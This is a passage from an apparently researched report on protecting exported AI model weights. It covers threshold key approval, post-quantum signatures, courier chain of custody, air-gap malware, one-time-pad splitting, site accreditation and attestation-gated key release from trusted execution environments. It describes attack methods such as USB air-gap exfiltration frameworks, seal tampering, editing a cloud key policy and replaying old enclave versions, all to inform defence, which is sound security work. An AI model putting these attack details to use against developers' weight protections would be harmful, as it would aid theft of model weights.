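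| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Adding a third holder to a 2-of-2 rule makes the key easier to use but almost triples the attacker's chances, because there are now three pairs to choose from. The 3-of-5 rule does better in both columns. The result is sensitive to the assumed 5 percent per holder. At 10 percent, the attacker's chance against 3-of-5 rises to 0.86 percent.

### When the holders fail together

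The formula's weakest assumption is that holders act independently. One who has agreed to help a foreign service may recruit another. If recruiting the first holder raises the chance of recruiting the second from 5 to 20 percent, the probability of defeating a 2-of-2 rule is 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent, which is four times the figure in the table. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve exports to make collusion harder.

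A state can also coerce several holders at once by threatening their families, and a senior executive can press several subordinates to approve something they have not checked. At SL5, RAND calls for physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, partly to make them harder to threaten or extort. The holders should also work under different managers, and preferably at different sites.

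Shared software is probably the most serious problem, because an attacker can exploit it without corrupting anyone. If all five holders approve exports on the same model of device, one flaw may expose all five keys. Let *c* be the probability that an attacker finds such a shared flaw and Q the probability from the binomial formula. The total is then:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*)Q

When *c* is 1 percent, the attacker's chance of defeating the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12 to 1.11 percent. Switching to a 5-of-9 rule lowers it only to 1.00 percent, because the shared flaw accounts for nearly all the risk. Once there are a handful of holders, giving them different equipment reduces the risk more than adding people does.

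The same weakness can mislead honest holders. If they all use one screen to check which model they are approving, an intruder who controls that screen can get five genuine signatures for the wrong package. Each approver should compare the package with the approved hash on a separate device. The SL5 draft requires different suppliers only for the encryption devices on links between sites, but the same reasoning applies here. NIST cautions that diverse equipment adds complexity and can lead to mistakes, so two or three kinds of device may be better than five.

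### Choosing algorithms that can be replaced

An export uses symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the chunks, and public-key cryptography for signatures and often for wrapping that key. A large quantum computer would break the public-key methods in common use today, such as RSA. It would weaken symmetric encryption with AES-256 much less, since the best known general attack would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The main danger is that a thief copies the ciphertext and wrapped key now and breaks the wrapping years later.

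NIST has already standardized several quantum-resistant algorithms. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) lists ML-KEM, which can be used to wrap keys, and the signature algorithms ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A developer can use these now but should be prepared to replace them.

An attack on the signature scheme HAWK, published in July 2026, shows why. HAWK was then a candidate for a further NIST signature standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the published code should recover a HAWK-256 key in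 about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The attack does not affect ML-DSA or the other signature candidates, and the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. But the search took only 60 hours and cost about $100,000. An SL5 attacker with $1 billion could pay for 10,000 such searches. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

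The same post expresses much more confidence in symmetric ciphers, whose messy structure makes them hard to break. Anthropic's second result supports this view. Mythos sped up an attack on a version of AES weakened to 7 rounds of scrambling, where AES-128 has 10 and AES-256 has 14. Even then, the attacker would have to obtain the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of their choosing, while a 1 TB export contains only about 2³⁶ blocks.

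The public-key parts of an export therefore most need a backup in case an algorithm is broken. A developer can sign each manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which rest on different mathematics, and set the guard to require both signatures. Together they take up at most about 55 kilobytes of a 1 TB package, so the greater efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction hardly matters here. If researchers break one algorithm, the other still protects the manifest while the developer installs a replacement. During that time, the guard must not accept the broken algorithm's signature alone, because an attacker could forge it.

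Replacing an algorithm works less well for key wrapping than for signatures. A forged signature is useful only while some guard or destination still accepts it, but a thief can keep a wrapped key and its ciphertext indefinitely, and changing the algorithm later doesn't protect copies already stolen. The developer should therefore protect the data key with two independent methods from the first export, for example ML-KEM combined with a symmetric key installed in the destination's hardware in advance, so that a thief has to defeat both.

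## Carrying encrypted weights between accredited domains

An encrypted and signed package can travel over a network link or on a drive that someone carries. Either way, an attacker may try to copy it en route. The example from here on is the 8-bit version of the 2-trillion-parameter model, a package of 2 TB.

### What the SL5 draft allows

Thiergart and colleagues set looser rules for the wider SL5 Network than for the Weight Enclaves inside it. Facilities in the wider network may exchange data over links with at least two inline network encryptors in series. An inline encryptor is a box at the edge of a facility that encrypts everything going out and decrypts everything coming in. The two boxes must come from different manufacturers, following a principle the NSA calls the "Rule of Two".

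Each box also needs validation to at least Level 3 (of four) under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic devices. The US government and its contractors can obtain encryptors certified to Type 1, a higher NSA standard, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest using these where the government cooperates. They say it is an open question whether Level 3 is enough against an SL5 attacker.

The rules for Weight Enclaves are stricter. No network may connect two of them directly, and transfers above the outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media. This means 2 TB of weights must go on media. A 1 GB adapter would fit under the limit, and the word "directly" seems to allow sending it between enclaves through the wider network.

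Any enclave traffic that leaves the shielded Red Zone must also run through a protected distribution system (hardened conduit with alarms). The usual rules for US intelligence facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend it to encrypted traffic too. A company can lay such conduit between neighboring buildings, but laying it across a country would be impractical.

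None of these rules permits a link to a data center that serves the public, no matter how many encryptors the link has. Weights for customers can therefore be exported only on carried media, and even that relies on a broad reading of a rule written for transfers between enclaves.

### Doubts about long-distance links

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even the long-distance links they allow can withstand a state attacker. If the links cannot, every large transfer between sites has to go by courier, which could rule out training one model at several distant sites.

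The doubt is well founded. States can tap cables, including the backbone of the internet, and RAND lists capturing weights in transit as one possible result. States can also compromise the encryptors. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read classified messages from dozens of countries that used its products. Using a second manufacturer as well would have helped those countries, unless the agencies also controlled it.

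Using encryptors from two manufacturers doesn't help if both rely on the same mathematics. Network encryptors often use public-key methods to agree on their keys, and some of these methods looked weaker in December 2026 than a few months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports that the NSA still urged organizations to upgrade, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

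An attacker who taps the line can easily store everything that crosses it. Twelve 2 TB exports a year total 24 TB, which fits on one or two large hard drives. To reduce the risk of later decryption, the developer can use quantum-resistant algorithms in both encryptors or have someone install symmetric keys in them by hand. The package also has its own encryption, so an attacker who defeated both encryptors would still need the data key.

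Encryptors also do not stop an intruder from using the link when no weights are being exported. They encrypt stolen data sent to a compromised machine at the other end just as they encrypt the weights.

### A courier's data rate

A courier is slower than a fast link but not slow. If the trip takes ten hours, 2 TB travels at an average of

16 × 10¹² bits / 36,000 seconds ≈ 444 Mbit/s,

which is 444 times the 1 Mbit/s outbound cap in the earlier example. Copying adds some time. At 500 MB per second, a typical speed for a drive with the common SATA connector, writing the package takes 67 minutes. Reading it back to check it takes as long again, and so does reading it at the destination. The whole transfer then takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, at an average of 333 Mbit/s.

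| | Encrypted network link | Encrypted drive with couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 2 TB | 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s | About 13 hours for a ten-hour trip |
| Copying the package en route | Possible at many points along the cable, often unnoticed | Requires getting hold of the drive |
| Use to an intruder between exports | Available all year | None while no drive leaves |
| Attacks on the cluster from outside | Through flaws in the encryptors or the connection | Through drives brought into the cluster |

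For three to twelve exports a year, half a day of travel is a small burden. Physical transport is harder to justify if a developer needs to move data constantly. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange their updates once a day on physical media. This would require at least 365 shipments a year, about 30 times as many as twelve exports, and each shipment would give an attacker another opportunity.

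### How malware crosses air gaps

Spies have long used drives to steal data from isolated networks. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then known to have been built to attack air-gapped networks. All 17 served espionage, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on files that Windows opens automatically when someone plugs in a drive.

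A typical malware framework first infects a computer that is connected to the internet, waits for someone to insert a USB drive, and copies itself onto it. When a person plugs the drive into an isolated machine, the malware runs, collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the connected computer, the malware sends the files out over the internet. About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, while the others could also bring in new commands.

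An export has the same parts: an isolated cluster, a data center connected to the internet, and a drive that travels from one to the other. An intruder who had infected machines at both ends could use the developer's couriers to carry stolen data out.

The true number of such frameworks is probably higher than 17, because ESET learns of new malware largely from reports its products send back, and computers on isolated networks send none. Some of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone noticed them. The attacks have continued. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET investigation of a group called GoldenJackal, which had stolen sensitive information from air-gapped European government systems at least three times, again with USB drives.

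ESET found no confirmed attack that crossed an air gap by sound, radio or another covert physical signal, although researchers have demonstrated many such methods. It advises defenders to deal first with the methods that real malware uses. An exporter should likewise protect the drive before defending against ultrasound.

Networks that are supposed to be isolated also connect to the outside by accident. Many US classified networks run automatic tests for this, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications happened about 300 times a year. RAND does not give the size of the networks or how long the connections lasted. But a single connection could be enough to steal the weights, because it might bypass the outbound cap. At 1 Gbit/s, copying out the 8-bit weights would take less than four and a half hours. RAND also describes how an attacker could provoke such a connection by disrupting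 a critical service, so that staff hurrying to repair it connect a debugging device to the isolated system.

This evidence does not favor a network link, because a link would let the same intruder steal data without waiting for a courier. The evidence also mostly concerns networks where many users often plug in drives, while an exporter handles perhaps a dozen shipments a year and can build special equipment for them.

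### Custody of the drive

Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on carried media but do not define them. Their draft has no chapter on protecting media, probably because it covers only what takes years to prepare. As a safeguard, a developer could use a chain of custody, in which a named person is responsible for the drive at all times and signs for each handover.

The chain starts at the writing station, which is the guard at the cluster's boundary. An operator takes a new drive at random from stock bought through several suppliers and records its serial number. The station writes the chunks, reads them back, and compares their hashes with those in the signed manifest.

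The station should write the package as one long sequence of data, without a file system, so that the receiving computer has no shortcut or autorun files to open. A USB device can identify itself as a keyboard and type commands. RAND notes that a drive that does this costs about $80, and a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control costs $180. A SATA drive cannot act as a keyboard, although its internal software could still attack a flaw in the computer that reads it. Write-once optical discs avoid that risk too because they have no processor. The package would fill twenty 100 GB discs.

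Two operators then lock the drive in a case, close it with numbered seals and photograph the seals. The destination gets the photographs and seal numbers by another route, so that nobody can replace the seals and the record together. A skilled team may be able to open a seal and restore it, so an intact seal is only moderate evidence that nobody has touched the drive. The hashes reliably detect any change to the package, but they can't show whether someone has copied it.

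Two couriers stay with the case at all times. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and the same rule makes sense on the road. Neither courier should have access to the data key. The route should avoid borders and overnight stops, which is possible on a ten-hour domestic trip. RAND warns that states often search devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection, and that capable attackers can reach devices left in hotel rooms. News outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied the laptop of former US commerce secretary Carlos Gutierrez during a state trip to China in 2007.

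Using two couriers makes bribery harder but can't stop an armed robbery. After a robbery, the developer knows that the package is gone and can refuse to release the key. Secret copying is more dangerous, but a slow drive makes it easier to detect. Copying 2 TB at 500 MB per second takes over an hour, so a tracking device in the case would show a suspicious stop. With a drive ten times as fast, copying would take less than seven minutes, about as long as a fuel stop. A well-equipped thief might save time by reading the memory chips directly, but would then have to reassemble the drive and restore the seals.

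At the destination, staff check the case, the seals and the serial number before they connect the drive to a dedicated receiving station. The station copies only the chunks listed in the manifest, checks the signature and the hashes, and sends the data through a diode into the destination's storage. It ignores everything else on the drive because a solid-state drive's hidden spare memory, often several percent of its capacity, could hold stolen secrets. On a 2 TB drive, 5 percent would be 100 GB.

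Finally, two people destroy the drive and sign a record of its destruction. Erasing it would be cheaper but unreliable, and RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data. A used drive should never go back to the cluster, since it could carry an attacker's commands, as the two-way frameworks did. Drives that only travel outward work somewhat like a diode, and the cost of replacing them is trivial for a dozen exports a year.

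### Splitting a shipment

The developer can also divide the package into two shipments, each of which is useless without the other. It generates a pad, a random string of bits as long as the encrypted package, and combines the two bit by bit. If the two bits are the same, the result is 0, and if they differ, it is 1. This operation is called exclusive or, written ⊕:

D = C ⊕ R

C is the encrypted package, R is the pad, and D is the result of combining them. If C begins with 1011 and R with 0110, D begins with 1101. Combining D with R recovers 1011. R and D travel in separate shipments.

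R is generated at random. D is just as random to anyone without R, because any package of that length could have produced D with some pad. A thief with only one shipment therefore learns nothing about the package's contents, regardless of later advances in computing power or mathematics.

The method doubles the volume to 4 TB, but it restores the protection that the weights' size provided before encryption. A thief who has copied D needs both the 32-byte key and the 2 TB pad, which is as hard to smuggle out of the cluster as the weights themselves.

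The pad must be truly random. If the developer expands it from a short seed, a thief can attack the seed, and the protection is again only as strong as a cipher's. A hardware generator that produces 1 Gbit/s takes about four and a half hours to make a 2 TB pad. The developer must also use each pad only once, because combining two packages made with the same pad cancels out the pad.

The two shipments should travel on different days with different couriers. The developer can send the pad, R, first and hold the second shipment until the destination reports that R arrived with its seals intact. If something looks wrong, the developer discards R and makes a new pad, and anyone who copied R has only random numbers.

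Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker manages to copy 2 percent of all shipments unnoticed. Over twelve exports in a year, the chance of getting at least one complete package is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. If the attacker has to copy two halves shipped separately, the chance falls to 0.04 percent per export and about 0.5 percent over the year. This assumes that the two copying attempts are independent, which they are not if one dispatcher plans both trips or both drives wait in the same storeroom. Splitting also does not protect against an intruder at the writing or receiving station, where both halves are present.

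### The delivery to Los Alamos

One physical delivery of a leading model's weights is partly documented. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, published in January 2025, describes a plan to work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory said Venado would move to a classified network and serve researchers from three national laboratories.

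The journalist Keating (2026) reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model (quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). On August 28, the laboratory announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 after moving to a classified network earlier that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Keating dates the move to August, so the weights may have arrived while Venado was still on a less protected network.

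The quoted passage mentions locks and guards but no encryption, key handling or destruction of the drives. The case shows that a leading developer has been willing to send weights by hand, but not how well the delivery would have withstood a state attacker. Los Alamos was also an easier destination than a commercial data center, because its users were government researchers on a classified network.

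### Accrediting both ends

Careful custody of a drive is of little use if the building that receives it is badly protected. Accreditation is a formal decision that a facility meets a standard and may hold a given kind of information. It gives the sender a reason to trust the destination before the first shipment. An inspector can check the walls, the staff vetting and the receiving station, which couriers cannot do when they deliver the drive.

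NIST notes that a transfer between organizations may require an agreement on how they will enforce the transfer's rules. For an export of weights, the agreement could set when responsibility for the package passes to the destination, how quickly the destination must report a broken seal, and who can order the weights destroyed. Accreditation determines which sites are on the guard's list of approved destinations. If a site loses its accreditation, the developer removes it from the list and stops sending it weights.

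The value of accreditation depends on who grants it. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the accrediting authority is the company's chief security officer or the site's own security manager. They ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with accreditation by a government. The officer works for a company that earns money from the export and may be under pressure to approve a site before a product launch. If another company owns the destination, the draft leaves open whose officer should decide. An outside or government inspector would be more independent, but a private developer cannot get government accreditation on demand.

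There is also no obvious standard to apply, since a data center that serves the public cannot meet the SL5 draft's rules. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, examined the most widely used alternatives, including NIST's main catalogues, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It found them useful for ordinary data centers but not designed for training AI models. For example, they do not sufficiently cover how to protect checkpoints, which the analysis describes as portable copies of the model. Outside classified facilities, they also rarely require enough shielding against stray signals.

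The analysis covers only training facilities with one owner and one user, and it warns that serving models and other forms of ownership make the problem harder. A destination's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that it can protect exported weights. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements specific to AI, as the SL5 draft does. Until someone does this for data centers that serve customers, a developer has to write its own standard for the destination and, under self-certification, decide whether the destination meets it.

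## Releasing the key only to verified hardware

An accredited data center can store the encrypted package but cannot run the model until the developer releases the data key. Accreditation alone is a weak reason to release it, because an intruder could change a server's software after the inspection. The developer can instead require signed evidence of a server's hardware and software each time the server requests the key.

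### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose memory neither the operating system nor the machine's operator can read. The hardware encrypts this memory, keeps other programs out and disables debugging tools that could pause the program inside or copy its data. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines that use some form of them. Engineers often call a TEE a secure enclave, but it differs from the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves, which are whole networks rather than part of a single computer.

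Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The hardware has to enforce the isolation, because anyone who controls the operating system can switch off its protections.

A large model runs mostly on accelerators, so a TEE on the main processor isn't enough. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, also have TEEs. The accelerator can decrypt the weights itself, or a TEE on the main processor can decrypt them and encrypt them again for the accelerator. A developer can also attach an accelerator without a TEE to the processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted.

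The paper does not cover the links between accelerators, which matter for the 2-trillion-parameter model because its 2 TB of weights would need at least 11 chips with 192 GB of memory each. Each chip has to supply its own evidence, and the links need encryption too.

### Measurement and attestation

When a protected server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Many machines combine them in a special register as each piece of software loads:

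new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the next piece)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings of bits. Software can update the register only in this way, so it can't set the register to a value of its choice. Suppose a server loads its firmware, then an operating system, then the program that serves the model. If an intruder has changed one line of the operating system, the register's second value is different, and so is every later one. The intruder can't restore the expected value afterwards, because that would mean finding an input that gives a chosen hash.

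The hardware then uses a private key stored in the chip to sign a document containing the measurements, called an attestation. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, so the developer can check remotely that a genuine chip produced the document. This check depends on the private key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could sign false measurements.

An attestation usually covers only what the machine loaded at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a resulting flaw in the company's platform, where one TEE encloses a whole server that later starts customers' programs. Two programs on the same server had identical attestations, so either could have obtained keys meant for the other. The company now also checks the individual program and its startup settings, and withholds the key if either has changed.

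### The key-release protocol

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted weights can sit on ordinary cloud storage. The program in the TEE gets the data key from a key service, which is the system that stores keys and decides on requests to use them. The exchange has four steps:

1. The program in the TEE generates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
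2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the temporary public key. The program sends it to the key service together with the wrapped data key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy.
4. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.

Software outside the TEE has to relay these messages, and an attacker may control that software. The attacker cannot substitute another public key, because the hardware's signature covers the original one. Forwarding someone else's genuine attestation is also useless, since only the TEE that produced it can decrypt the reply.

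An attacker could still reuse an old attestation. With brief access to one server, the attacker might extract its temporary private key, then use that key and the matching attestation to request keys for months after losing access. To prevent this, the key service can begin each exchange by sending a random number it has never used before, called a challenge, and accept only an attestation that contains it.

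### What the policy must pin down

The protocol is only as strict as the policy in step 3. For an export, the policy should cover at least six things.

| Condition | What the key service checks | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | The individual identity of every processor and accelerator | The attacker buys a genuine chip of the same model and tampers with it in a laboratory |
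| Firmware | Minimum versions, with debugging switched off | The attacker installs an old version with a known flaw |
| Code | Measurements of the serving program and its startup settings | A different program obtains the key and copies out the weights |
| Model | The hash of the signed manifest | A server approved for a weaker model obtains the key to the strongest one |
| Site | The building where each chip is registered | Someone moves an approved server to a less protected building |
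| Expiry | The last date for releasing the key | The attacker uses an approval that everyone has forgotten |

A valid signature on an attestation proves only that some genuine chip produced it, and an SL5 attacker can buy genuine chips. The developer should therefore record the identity of each chip while accrediting the site and release keys only to those chips.

The server's location is the hardest condition to check, because an ordinary attestation doesn't include it. The list of chips shows where each one is supposed to be, and guards and inspections have to keep it there. The symmetric key that the developer installs at the destination in advance can also help if it sits in a separate device fixed to the building, because a server removed from the site can't use it.

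A debugging mode can make all the other conditions for releasing the key ineffective. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if a TEE can decrypt the weights with debugging on, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

### Checking the program behind the hash

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. The developer has to connect the approved hash to source code that people have read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that contains no secrets and can load and run many models. Everyone involved can then inspect its code, which should rarely need to change.

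A compromised build machine can turn harmless source code into a malicious program. Reproducible builds guard against this by having several parties build the program separately and approve it only if their files match exactly, as with the paired conversions of the weights. Compiling the program, bundling it with the libraries it needs and packaging the bundle for the TEE must all produce identical results. Even a different build date stored in the file would change the hash. Where an exact match is impossible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, but they have to judge whether each difference is harmless.

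Matching builds can still share a flaw, because two teams that downloaded the same altered tools might produce identical malicious files. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Aumasson and Merino showed that utilities for building TEE programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network replace them. The teams should therefore get their tools by separate routes and include as little outside software as possible.

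*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log, export or leak data. Cohere wants to reassure customers about their data, but a developer protecting weights needs the same assurance, because software that can leak a customer's question may also be able to leak the model's weights.

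### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support checking attestations | The provider, or an intruder with administrator rights, can get around the policy |
| A machine belonging to the developer | Cloud administrators have no control over it | The developer has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network |
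| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The key is hard to preserve when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but the paper gives an example of how it can fail. An attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in the developer's storage, and looks up which key protects them. With a simple edit to that key's policy, the attacker gains permission to decrypt the weights, and the key service then allows the decryption.

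The attacker in this example never has to break into a TEE, because an administrator could change the policy that required an attestation. The developer can require several people to approve any policy change, which would stop someone who has stolen one account. It would not stop the cloud provider or a spy inside that company, because the provider has physical and network access to the key service.

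A developer can keep the cloud provider's administrators out of the process by releasing the key from its own machine. Whoever administers that machine can presumably still change the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic seem to overstate the benefit when they say this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing it. The developer also has to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could let a malicious program pass. If the training cluster is isolated, the machine would also have to sit outside it to answer requests over a network.

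Putting the key service inside the TEE removes the need for an outside connection, but the developer still has to build the service securely and get the attestation checks right. Some TEEs also have no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep its keys in protected memory and never shut down. A power failure would erase them. Losing them is inconvenient for a service with thousands of keys, but for an exported model the developer can send the key again. The developer can also keep the same key in several TEEs with separate power supplies.

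### Keeping the key service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest "controlled availability". The key service stays offline by default, and a person or an automatic system connects it only when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights. While the service is offline, an attacker with a stolen administrator password can't log in to it. Manual connection is safer because an attacker may find a way to trigger an automatic one.

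This works well for exports. If the developer connects the key service for one hour at each of twelve exports a year, it is reachable 0.14 percent of the time. It works much less well for everyday serving, because a server loses the data key whenever it restarts. In a data center with 1,000 servers that each restart once a month, the key service would receive about 33 requests a day, and someone would have to connect it more than once an hour.

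The developer can combine the two by releasing the data key once to a local TEE at the data center. That TEE stays online and passes the key to each restarting server after checking the server's attestation. An intruder can attack the TEE at any time, but the TEE holds only the keys for the models at that site.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise logging every decryption request. A developer can compare this log with a separate record of server starts. If the log shows 34 releases on a day when 33 servers started, the developer should find out where the extra key went.

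### Wrapping the key from one TEE to another

RAND sets a stricter condition for SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it requires the key that encrypts the weights to be generated and stored within the TEE. RAND also wants the TEE to withstand physical attacks and its code to be specified in advance, audited and signed. The two companies conclude that the condition on keys effectively requires the key service to run inside the TEE.

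An export cannot literally meet the requirement that the data key never leave the TEE that generated it. The training cluster needs that key to encrypt the weights, and the data center needs the same key to decrypt them.

RAND gave only brief directions on confidential computing, as Irregular, the company formerly called Pattern Labs, notes. The paper with Anthropic goes into more detail but covers only inference. It mentions that a developer could train a model inside a TEE and prepare it for deployment there, and leaves the design of such a system open. A transfer between two sites could work as follows:

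1. The source TEE, in the training cluster, generates the data key *K* and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The destination TEE, at the data center, generates a temporary key pair. Its hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key *P*.
3. The source TEE checks the attestation against its policy and computes *W* = Wrap(*P*, *K*, *h*), where *h* is the hash of the package's signed manifest.
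4. The destination TEE unwraps *K*, checks that *h* matches the manifest and decrypts the weights.
5. The destination TEE generates a new key *K*′, encrypts the weights again for local storage and erases *K*. The source TEE erases *K* as well.

*K* never exists unencrypted outside a TEE. *K*′ satisfies even a literal reading of RAND's condition, because the destination generates it and never sends it anywhere. Re-encrypting 2 TB takes about 33 minutes at 1 GB per second. Erasing *K* also limits the value of any copy of the package that a thief made in transit. A later break-in at the data center might reveal *K*′, but *K*′ cannot decrypt that copy.

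This might not satisfy RAND's rule, because *K* is held in two TEEs rather than one, but it seems to serve the rule's purpose of keeping the key away from operators and administrators. The developer can make the policy part of the source TEE's measured code, so that no administrator can edit it the way one could in the Amazon example. Approving another server would then require a new version of the code and another round of signatures.

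The machine that checks the encrypted package before it leaves the cluster also needs *K*, so it should run in a TEE too and receive *K* the same way. If training takes place outside a TEE, unencrypted weights still exist elsewhere in the cluster, but the source TEE is still worth having because the outbound cap does little to protect the key.

### Release when the training cluster can only receive

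The exchange needs messages in both directions. If the training cluster has only an inward diode, an attestation can enter within seconds, but everything that leaves, including the challenge and the wrapped key *W*, has to travel by courier.

The simplest solution uses two trips. The couriers who deliver the encrypted package also carry a challenge from the source TEE. The destination TEE includes the challenge in its attestation, which it sends in through the diode. The source TEE checks the attestation and produces *W*, and a second pair of couriers delivers it. If each trip takes ten hours, delivering a 2 TB package takes about 13 hours and 20 minutes, and the second trip brings the total to about 23 hours and 20 minutes.

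A developer that splits its package into two shipments already makes two trips, so the first can carry the random pad and the challenge, and the second the other half of the package and *W*. The attestation between the trips shows that an approved TEE is ready, and staff can report the condition of the seals by the same route.

The source TEE can also check that an attestation is recent without sending a challenge. Some organizations regularly publish random numbers that nobody can predict. If the destination TEE includes the number published at 9:00 in its attestation, and the source TEE receives the attestation at 9:05 by its own clock, the attestation is at most five minutes old. The source TEE can wrap the key before the package leaves, so one trip is enough.

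| | Carried challenge | Published random number |
|---|---|---|
| Outward trips | Two | One |
| Time until the data center can decrypt | About 23 hours | About 13 hours |
| Source of the random number | The training cluster | An outside publisher |
| After a robbery of the package | The developer can withhold the key | The thief has *W* but still needs the destination's private key |

A dishonest publisher could give an attacker its numbers in advance. The developer can reduce this risk by combining numbers from several publishers, so that the attacker needs all of them to cooperate. For perhaps a dozen exports a year, the carried challenge still seems the better choice, since it takes only ten more hours and requires no trust in outsiders.

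With either method, the attestation is at least ten hours old when *W* arrives. Its age is a limited problem because the temporary private key exists only in the memory of the TEE that produced the attestation. If that TEE restarts, the key is lost and nobody can unwrap *K*, so the destination should run two TEEs on separate power supplies, and the source TEE should wrap *K* to both. The remaining danger is that someone breaks into the destination TEE during the trip. If the developer learns of a new flaw in time, it can call the couriers back.

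Lists of withdrawn hardware certificates also need to be recent. They can come in through the diode, but an attacker who controls the outside network can hold them back to keep the source TEE from receiving notice of a compromised chip. The source TEE should release the key only if it has received a signed list within, say, the past day.

The diode also gives attackers a way to send malicious data directly to the source TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in the code that reads incoming data could let an attacker take over the program in a TEE. Attestations should have a fixed format and length so that the code that reads them is short enough to check thoroughly.

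With the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the outgoing message (*W* and its signature) takes up a little over 6 kilobytes, which fits in three QR codes on a sheet of paper. Paper is useful because nobody can hide 2 TB of weights on it, as they could on a drive. A compromised source TEE could still print a key wrapped for the attacker. To catch this, two TEEs from different manufacturers can each compute *W* using random numbers that both contributed to, and the guard prints the message only if the results match.

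### Withdrawing permission

A developer has to stop releasing keys to software that turns out to be unsafe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker starts an old version of the serving program that has a known flaw. The old version's attestation is genuine, so the key service sends it the key if its measurement is still on the approved list. The attacker then exploits the flaw to take the key or the weights. The developer should remove a version's measurement from the list as soon as it retires that version, and do the same for old firmware.

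Removal prevents only future releases. A TEE that already has the data key can keep using it, and a thief who has extracted the key and copied the encrypted weights can decrypt them at any time.

A developer can limit the delay for uncompromised servers by making permission temporary. The program in the TEE has to renew its permission at fixed intervals, and if it can't, it stops serving and erases the key. With daily renewals, a server that follows this rule stops within a day of losing its approval, but an attacker who has taken control of the program can remove the rule.

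Sending daily renewals from the isolated cluster would require at least 365 outgoing messages a year. The developer could instead run a renewal service outside the cluster that signs permissions but never holds the data key. An intruder who took over this service could keep a withdrawn server running but could not obtain the key from it.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

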